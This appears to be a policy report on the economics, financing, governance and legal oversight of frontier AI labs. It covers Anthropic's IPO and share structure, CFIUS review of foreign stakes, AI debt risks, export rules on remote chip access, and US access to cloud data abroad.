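Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls probably explain part of American labs' advantage in compute over Chinese labs. They can't explain the advantage over Britain and France, which could buy the chips, or the American lead that existed before the controls.

Light regulation is an even weaker explanation for the early lead. The European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models only in August 2025, long after the gap had opened. Britain never adopted a comparable law, and Google still bought its best lab. Regulation may matter more from now on, especially if it delays the release of new models.

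Permission to build and a connection to the electricity grid have more to do with where the computers are. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the value of the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. It estimates that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A one-year delay would cost an American project about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, because the chips earn nothing until they have power.

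OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, the same month that the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for "AI gigafactories". By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Fast construction attracts computers, but the companies that use them can stay elsewhere. The Emirates, for example, rank above the United States in the model but have produced no lab to rival OpenAI.

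### What could reverse, and what feeds on itself

The American advantage in construction is fragile. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that if American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A long war in the Gulf could push the Emirates down to sixth. Foreign subsidies would have to be very large to have a similar effect, because most of the cost is computer equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. Even doubling American electricity prices would do less damage than a year's delay. A government that wants data centers would probably do better to shorten the wait for grid connections than to subsidize developers.

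Political decisions could reverse immigration. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The full effect of such a fall takes years to appear because the researchers who came earlier are still there. Barring foreigners from sensitive jobs at the labs, as some have proposed, could have a faster effect because it would apply to people already in the country.

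The cloud companies' spare cash is running out. Capital spending by the five hyperscalers has been growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow about 23 percent, so Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. They can still borrow, and can help others to borrow. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders financing one purchase of Google chips for Anthropic's use accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt, which the chip company Broadcom had partly guaranteed, but wanted 8.5 percent on a riskier portion without the guarantee. Lenders of the riskier portion are also repaid later, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference. A European lab without a comparable supplier to guarantee its debt would probably have to pay more interest or borrow less.

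Of the causes, revenue most clearly reinforces itself. A better model brings in customers, whose payments buy compute that helps build the next model. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while its compute bill grew from $2.3 billion to $9 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that the company made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026.

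This cycle depends on customers paying extra for the best model. If a cheaper model that is six months behind becomes good enough for most work, the leaders will earn less from each advance while still owing their cloud companies for computers ordered years ahead. Slower sales would hurt the American labs more than rivals that could never borrow or spend as much.

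## Who finances frontier AI, and what power does finance give?

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19. An S-1 is the prospectus a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's S-1 describes in unusual detail how an independent frontier lab pays for its computers and what its investors receive in return, which is a claim on future profits but surprisingly little control.

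### What Anthropic has raised and what it owes

Before its listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Anthropic and some of its shareholders then sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

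Seven chip and cloud companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $0.5 billion from an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Google's $10 billion counted toward an investment it had already agreed to make, according to a prospectus passage quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*.

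Even these sums are small compared with what Anthropic has agreed to spend. In October, Mowshowitz put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The latest figure for all its commitments is $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the proceeds of the listing and the sale to suppliers, come to about $240 billion, just over a quarter of its total commitments.

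That easily covers the $70 billion due within a year. After that, most of the money has to come from customers or new investors. Spending $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 means spending an average of over $100 billion a year. Anthropic's sales in October were running at about $81 billion a year, so it could not meet these commitments from its present revenue even if it had no other costs.

Anthropic's headline losses are a poor guide to whether it can pay its bills. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion in return for the right to take shares worth $1 billion at the time of the loan. If the share price triples, the company owes shares worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss without paying out any cash. The operating result is a better guide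 because it excludes these revaluations. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when compute costs equalled 58 percent of revenue.

### How the founders kept control

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to make company decisions. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describe the classes as follows.

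| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9 percent in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
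| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters only | No |

The founders' 50.1 percent is a fixed proportion of the vote, so it stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells. A fund that bought 2 percent of the Class A shares would have about 1 percent of the vote. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, doesn't control the company alone. If there is no majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A voters, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

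The founders added this arrangement late. In the first of seven drafts of the S-1, the trust held control, according to a lawyer who compared the drafts in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The trust has five members with no financial interest in the company, and it elects four of the seven directors. It doesn't run the business, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Voting power alone doesn't determine how well such bodies restrain a lab in practice.

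The founders' share can also end. If the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without paying for it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace them all at once. The trust could keep its majority of the board.

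Amazon and Google each own over 9 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth more than $100 billion at the IPO price. A stake that size would normally bring a board seat, but as strategic partners they hold largely non-voting shares, which give them almost no formal power. Their business contracts give them more power. Marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring in about 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic owes all three large minimum payments for computing. A dispute over those contracts could damage Anthropic much faster than a vote at its annual meeting could.

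### The other labs

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. It raised $75 billion at first, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to sell extra shares. Investors who want a stake in xAI must also invest in SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's, which spreads it among seven people.

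OpenAI remains private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not rush to list (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). The company is now preparing to list in 2027, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent, but only the foundation received the right to appoint and remove the directors, which gave it far more control than Microsoft.

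The remaining two American frontier labs belong to Google's parent, Alphabet, and to Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. So shareholder power over all five leading American labs rests largely with 11 people and one foundation. This concentration protects the labs from a takeover, foreign or domestic. It also means that American pension funds with large holdings in these companies have little more say than a Qatari fund.

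### What Singapore and the Gulf states bought

GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025 and co-led its $65 billion round in May 2026. An investor that leads a round helps set the price and usually puts in a large sum. It may ask for a board seat but isn't guaranteed one. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders, including GIC, are now a permanent minority.

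Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* reports that the Qatar Investment Authority also took part in the September 2025 round. State funds rarely publish the terms of such stakes, but an earlier sale gives some idea of them. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned about 8 percent of Anthropic and had to sell its stake in 2024. The largest buyer, an Abu Dhabi investment company, paid about $500 million for non-voting shares. Anthropic reportedly cited national security in refusing to let FTX sell to Saudi Arabia.

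A passive investor can still gain influence over a company that hopes to raise more money from it. Amodei acknowledged this in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He wanted Gulf investment that was purely financial, but he worried that the prospect of future rounds would give the investors soft power, and that the largest sums might come with other requests. Share registers don't show this kind of influence. It is probably weaker now that Anthropic can raise $80 billion from the public in a day, but it could return if raising money became harder.

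The United States also has leverage over Gulf states because they want American chips, and it has used its control over those chips to attract their investment. In a May 2025 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised to invest in data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

### When Washington reviews foreign money

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell. In 2023, the government reportedly made a venture fund backed by Saudi Aramco give up its shares in Rain AI, an American chip startup that Altman had also funded.

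CFIUS first asks whether the investor gains control, meaning the power to decide important matters, even if the investor never uses it. A stake of any size can give control. A purchase of up to 10 percent of the votes is exempt from this test if the investor is genuinely passive, but a smaller stake with a veto over the budget might not be.

A law of 2018 extended reviews to some investments that give no control. It applies to businesses that make critical technologies, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data, and a frontier lab probably qualifies on more than one count. CFIUS can review even a tiny stake in such a business if it gives the investor one of these rights:

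- access to technical information that isn't public;
- a seat on the board, a seat as an observer, or the right to nominate someone to one;
- a part in important decisions about the technology or data, other than by voting shares.

Suppose a Singaporean state fund buys 1 percent of Anthropic's Class A shares on the Nasdaq and receives the same accounts as everyone else. CFIUS would normally have no basis for a review. If Anthropic also let the fund send an observer to board meetings, CFIUS could review the deal even though the fund would have no vote on the board. Financial information doesn't count as technical information, so the fund could study Anthropic's profit margins without giving CFIUS grounds for a review, but not its training methods.

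Most of these filings are voluntary. One exception is that a foreign investor must file if it acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government owns at least 49 percent of the investor. GIC would have to file if it acquired that many votes, but Class N shares could never bring it to the threshold because they carry no ordinary votes. The law gives labs a good reason to offer foreign states stakes with only financial rights. It is much less suited to the soft power that worried Amodei, because a lab's hope of future investment can give an investor influence without any contract.

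### American money in Chinese AI

The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. Treasury rules in force since January 2025 prohibit Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops AI for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. They also ban investment in any that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data consist mainly of biological sequences. Above 10^23 operations but below those limits, the investor may go ahead but must notify the Treasury.

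The thresholds still allowed Americans to invest in some strong Chinese labs. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3, the base of the R1 model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Judging by compute alone, an American could have invested in its developer after notifying the Treasury.

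Publicly traded shares are largely exempt from the rules, so Americans could have been among the buyers when shares of the Chinese lab MiniMax rose by almost half in early December 2026. The rules make more sense as a way to limit Chinese labs' access to the contacts, advice and prestige that come with American venture investors than as an attempt to cut off their cash, which Chinese state funds and large companies can supply. In December 2025 Congress wrote the restrictions into law and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new rules.

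### What a listed lab has to reveal

A company that lists in the United States must publish audited annual accounts and quarterly results. It must also describe its main risks, name its largest shareholders, disclose dealings with insiders and file its most important contracts. It has four business days to report some events, such as a change of control. It has the same time to report a cyberattack once it decides the attack was material, although the attorney general can delay publication for national security reasons.

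Whether a lab must disclose a fact to investors depends almost entirely on whether the fact is "material". American courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. The theft of a frontier model's weights would almost certainly be material. A worrying result in a safety test might not be, unless it threatened sales or exposed the company to lawsuits. Securities law also does not require a lab to publish its training methods, describe an unreleased model or reveal who its users are, and the lab can black out sensitive terms in the contracts it files.

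The SEC can press a company to make its claims more careful. A lawyer writing for Legal 500 attributes several changes between Anthropic's drafts to the agency's staff, though the staff's letters were not yet public. In one change, Anthropic added a warning that its "run-rate revenue", a projection from recent sales, includes revenue from customers it later cuts off for breaking its rules. But the SEC doesn't decide whether a business is safe. Anthropic was free to sell its shares once it had warned investors of the risks, including government action and a catastrophic AI incident that could cause damage too large to insure.

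Public filings are still much better than the leaks that outsiders relied on before. Investors learned from Anthropic's own filing that it had returned to an operating loss, but it took unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal to reveal that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. A company's own government could demand such figures while the company is private. Foreign governments, customers and researchers usually can't, but they can read them once the company is listed on a stock exchange.

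### Borrowing and circular deals

The large cloud companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers. The Bank of England estimated in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that these companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as in 2025. That would be about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

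Bonds are only the visible part of the hyperscalers' financial exposure to AI, which the Bank put above $4 trillion in total, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Some of this exposure comes from off-balance-sheet deals. Typically, a separate company borrows to buy chips or a building and rents them to the technology company, which then reports less debt. In the latest such deal, SpaceX arranged $32 billion of borrowing for chips in November.

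The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (quoted in Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Anthropic's financing is an example of this circularity. Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic uses, agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. Broadcom agreed in 2026 to buy $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, and is also guaranteeing part of the debt for chips that Anthropic will use.

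There is nothing improper about a supplier investing in its customer. If Anthropic's customers pay for its models, everyone in the circle gets real money. But a single mistake can cause several losses at each of several companies. If demand for Claude were weaker than expected, Broadcom could lose chip sales, see its notes fall in value and have to pay on its guarantee. Amazon and Google are also exposed. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a Fortune estimate that about half of their recent profit gains from AI came from marking up their Anthropic shares.

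Debt also gives outsiders power that Anthropic's founders withheld from shareholders. Shareholders without votes can do little except sell, but unpaid creditors can sue, seize collateral or push the company toward bankruptcy, where a 50.1 percent vote counts for much less. Anthropic has only $6.2 billion of debt, according to AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50*, so its lenders are not yet important. Its cloud and chip suppliers could be, because they are owed most of the $900 billion. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The share structure helps Anthropic keep that promise under pressure from investors, but its ability to resist suppliers depends on whether it can pay its bills.

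### What a market fall would do

In 2026, the Nasdaq index had its worst November since 2008, and Nvidia lost more than $2 trillion of market value from its October peak, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*. After a report on December 4 that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at $50 billion a year, about 20 percent below its target, shares in Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fell about 8 percent that morning, and those of the cloud company CoreWeave fell 11 percent. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* rightly cautions that weak sales at one company don't prove that demand for AI has collapsed, but the fall does show how many firms' share prices depend on a single lab's growth.

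Investors were still willing to fund AI labs, but they had become choosier between them. Anthropic completed its record listing in the middle of that bad November. Its shares then fell as low as $73.85 but recovered to $111.78 by December 2. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

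A deeper and longer fall would hurt some labs more than others. Anthropic could pay a year's commitments from cash and have well over $100 billion left. OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade and reportedly loses far more money than Anthropic. If it couldn't raise more money, it would have to renegotiate with suppliers, train smaller models or find a buyer. Google and Meta could continue on their advertising income, though probably more slowly.

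A crash would do more to slow American frontier AI development and leave it in fewer hands than to move it abroad, because the computers would stay where they are. If the owner of chips in Texas went bankrupt, the chips would still work, and someone would buy them at a discount. Foreign state funds would be among the few investors with money to invest, and the US government would have to choose whether to admit them on better terms, let a hyperscaler absorb a failing lab, or intervene itself.

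### Public backing and public ownership

A loan guarantee is the cheapest form of public support, and it can be valuable to the borrower without costing the government anything at first. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested one for data centers in November 2025, then quickly said that the company was not seeking it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. The two parts of the Broadcom-backed loan carry interest rates of 8.5 and 5.75 percent. If a guarantee lowered the rate on $100 billion of debt by the same amount, the borrower would save $2.75 billion a year. Taxpayers would carry the risk of default and receive none of the profits unless the terms gave them a share.

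The US government has recently taken stakes in companies on different terms. In June 2025 it received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters but no claim on profits. In August 2025 it agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for about 10 percent of the shares. It took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill for a 50 percent public stake in AI.

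One argument for public ownership is that if AI makes a few companies extremely valuable while other people lose work, a public stake would give those people part of the gain without the government having to tax it later. Public money also paid for some of the early research, and taxpayers might have to rescue the financial system if AI borrowing went wrong, so they have a fair claim to part of the profit. Anthropic has accepted a weak version of this idea, since it plans to commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund.

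One objection is cost, since half of Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $550 billion at the IPO price. If Congress took them without payment, the owners would sue under the Constitution's ban on taking private property without just compensation, and the threat of seizure alone would make it harder for labs to raise the hundreds of billions of dollars they still need. A levy that labs paid in new shares might stand a better chance in court, but it would dilute existing investors just as much.

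Ownership would also give the government a reason to be lenient with the companies it regulates. If it owned half of Anthropic, a 10 percent fall from the IPO price would cost it about $55 billion, and an order to withdraw an unsafe model could easily cause such a fall. An independent fund could keep the shares separate from the regulators, but Congress would still notice the loss. The government already gains from the labs' success through taxes, but ownership would make this conflict of interest far larger.

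People disagree more sharply about control. Those who think private firms shouldn't decide how the state uses a decisive technology may want the government to have authority inside the labs. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives others a reason to fear that authority, because a government with enough shareholder votes could replace managers who refused to help with domestic surveillance. Foreign customers might also trust a lab less if the US government owned half of it. The hospital in Munich would have to consider whether the government could get its data as an owner, as well as through the law.

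A stake would not necessarily give the government that authority. If the public owned half of Anthropic's Class A shares on today's terms, it would have about 25 percent of the general vote. The founders would still have 50.1 percent, and the trust would still choose four of the seven directors. A bill meant to share the profits could leave those rules alone, but a bill meant to give the public control would have to rewrite them or create a golden share, which would cost almost nothing.

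## What can the United States see or stop through American cloud companies?

American law can require Amazon, Google or Microsoft to hand over a customer's data or drop the customer, even when the customer and the computers are both in Germany. This power doesn't depend on the government owning shares in the companies. Different laws cover renting chips, disclosing data, ending a service and operating data centers abroad, and each leaves gaps.

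### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls on civilian technology. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or change hands abroad. A company in Shanghai that rents a chip in Singapore receives none of these from the data center, because the chip stays in Singapore and the company gets only the results of its calculations.

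When a cloud provider asked for advice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that supplying computing capacity is a service outside its export regulations. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that this put the burden of compliance on the user. For example, if an engineer in Ohio uploads controlled missile drawings to a server in Ireland, the exporter is the engineer rather than the cloud company.

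*Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*, a January 2011 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applied the same logic to the provider's staff. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats like a shipment abroad. BIS decided that a cloud company does not make a deemed export when a foreign administrator on its staff can see a customer's controlled files. BIS (2014) then addressed software that customers use over the internet without downloading it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, concluded that with this opinion in place, providers could serve customers in other countries without an export license as long as no controlled software or technology moved.

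This reasoning suited a time when the machine or the program was the valuable thing. It fits AI training badly, because training produces the model's weights, which the customer can download and keep.

Chinese companies have used the doctrine to rent advanced Nvidia chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s, also Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. These rentals were legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, and they would also have been legal if the chips had been in the United States.

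### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended much of this freedom on November 19. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that it knows will give companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo access to a large amount of compute. Data centers that already serve such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

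The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch figure that equates this to about 750 H100s. About 330 B200s would reach it, so INF Tech's rental was roughly seven times the limit and Tencent's about 45 times. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with the same peak speed as an H100. Training it on 750 of those chips would take about five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute in one data center to train a strong model of late 2024, provided the data center has no other Chinese customers. That is far too little compute to train a frontier model of late 2026.

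Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to "linked data centers" together, so splitting work between sites that operate as one system doesn't avoid it. Chips used only to recommend products or posts are exempt, which leaves much of the ordinary business of companies like ByteDance unaffected.

The rule also lets the US government see more. Exporters have to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data center cannot or will not tell them, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a violation, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. The duty extends to the customers' own customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a non-Chinese company that rents the chips and trains a model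 for a Chinese one.

It is unclear whether BIS had the authority to do this. BIS argues that a data center changes the use of its chips when it starts serving Chinese companies, and that the law already counts a change of use as a transfer. But as WilmerHale observes, BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The bill's Senate sponsors argued that the existing statute does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), and a company challenging the rule could quote them. The government also seems to have been divided, since *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

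BIS also says that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. An older rule requires a license for chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads this to cover any data center that rents more than half its compute to such a company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that the ban existed all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deals "contestable". Because of the legal risk, Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

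### What Congress could add

Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a control on operators of data centers outside the United States, and a sale of chips between American companies inside the country is not an export. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in Congress, would close this gap. It would let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of any controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The definition makes no exception for machines in the United States. It also isn't limited to chips, so it could cover remote use of a controlled AI model. The U.S. government already treated such use as an export in June 2026, without the bill.

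The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. A narrower measure, the AI Overwatch Act, is closer to becoming law. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The act includes provisions against Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the November draft as a permanent ban on both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Eastland reports that the sales ban would last at least 18 months, so its length depends on the final wording.

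Banks have to check who their clients are, but American cloud companies have had no comparable general duty. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal had not closed the gap by May 2026, when Tan found that the government had taken few steps against rentals of either kind. Checks would be hard to enforce anyway, because a renter can hide behind shell companies or spread its work across several clouds.

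### The case for leaving the gap open

Supporters of controls think it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip but allow its rental. Tan sets out the case for allowing rental. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, but they are able to, and American law lets intelligence agencies collect information from them about foreigners abroad. A Chinese lab that trains its model on an American cloud may therefore reveal how good the model is and how much compute it needed. If the lab used Huawei chips in Guizhou instead, Washington would have to get that information some other way.

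The other part of the case is that Washington could cut off rented compute quickly if Chinese AI became more dangerous, but it can carry out that threat only once. Afterward, Chinese companies would invest more in domestic chips, and Beijing might retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports. Supporters of limits reply that unlimited rentals already weaken American leverage, because China has less reason to bargain over chips that its companies can use anyway.

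Tan also identifies a weakness in the argument from visibility. Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because they know that American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States, so the gap was widest where Washington could see least. The November rule may have changed this by accident. If Chinese labs move their rentals to northern Virginia, as one former official expects, American agencies will be able to see more of their work, but BIS will have less power to stop it.

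### A warrant for data in Frankfurt

In December 2013 American drug investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which the company kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant could not reach data stored abroad. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States.

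Suppose prosecutors in Boston suspect an administrator at the hospital in Munich of billing an American insurer for invented patients, and believe the administrator wrote the invoices with the American lab's model. To get the text of the administrator's requests and the model's answers, they would ask a federal judge for a warrant and would have to show probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonable to expect evidence of a crime in the account. They could get basic details, such as the account holder's name and means of payment, with a subpoena, which no judge has to approve in advance.

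The prosecutors would serve the warrant on the lab, or on the cloud company if it held the data. They could also ask the judge to forbid the company from telling the hospital about the warrant. Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises prosecutors to seek data from an organization directly, rather than from its cloud provider, unless this would harm the investigation. Here they might fear that the administrator would delete the evidence.

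The lab would then have to work out which data the warrant covers. Possession and custody concern who holds the data, but control is broader. Many American courts ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it could obtain them in practice. A parent company usually controls what its wholly owned subsidiary holds, so the lab could not avoid the warrant by giving the files to a subsidiary in Frankfurt. The lab would have a much better argument that it lacked control if an independent German company ran the machines and the lab's own staff could not log in.

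The lab could ask the judge to cancel or narrow the warrant. The CLOUD Act gives providers 14 days to object that disclosure might break foreign law, but only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with Washington under the act. Britain and Australia were the first to reach one. Without an agreement that covers Germany, the lab would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges weigh another country's interests against American ones.

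Under European law, a company in the European Union generally may not transfer personal data just because a foreign court orders it. An international agreement or another legal ground must support the transfer, and fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue. But American judges have often ordered disclosure despite foreign prohibitions, and a lab in San Francisco is likely to fear contempt of court at home more than a possible fine abroad.

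On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The Senate's record shows that the inquiry's rapporteur asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data, entrusted to it through the state's purchasing agency, to the American government without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, and added that it had never happened. He also testified that Microsoft examines each request and resists those without a proper legal basis.

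Amazon has reported that since 2020 it has given the US government no content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. Prosecutors have the legal power to demand such data, but they seem to use it very little against large organizations. Company reports are less informative about intelligence requests, because American law allows companies to publish the number of those requests only in broad ranges.

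### What encryption changes

A warrant for encrypted files is of little use if only the customer has the key. The CLOUD Act doesn't require companies to be able to decrypt their customers' data, so a cloud company that stored the hospital's archive encrypted this way couldn't hand over anything readable.

The hospital can't protect its use of a model in the same way. To draft a letter, the model has to process the patient's notes in readable form on the lab's computers. Specialized chips can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a sealed part of the processor. This makes it much harder for the operator to read the notes, but the hospital still has to trust the chip's designer and whoever wrote the software that runs in the sealed part.

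How long the lab keeps the data may matter more. A warrant for stored records can't produce a conversation that the lab has deleted or never saved. Some labs offer business customers contracts under which they keep nothing after sending the answer. Investigators who wanted future conversations would need a wiretap order, which is harder to get.

### Surveillance under Section 702

Unlike the CLOUD Act, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to target foreigners outside the United States to collect foreign intelligence. The government can compel American communications providers to help, and the target doesn't have to be suspected of a crime. A special court approves the general categories of intelligence and the procedures for up to a year at a time, and analysts then choose individual targets without asking a judge. The government reported 268,590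 targets for 2023.

Foreign intelligence is a broad category that includes information about other countries' military capabilities and foreign affairs. A Chinese engineer who trains models on an American cloud would be an obvious target. A hospital administrator in Munich would normally be of no interest, but could not check whether they had been targeted, because the orders are kept secret from their targets.

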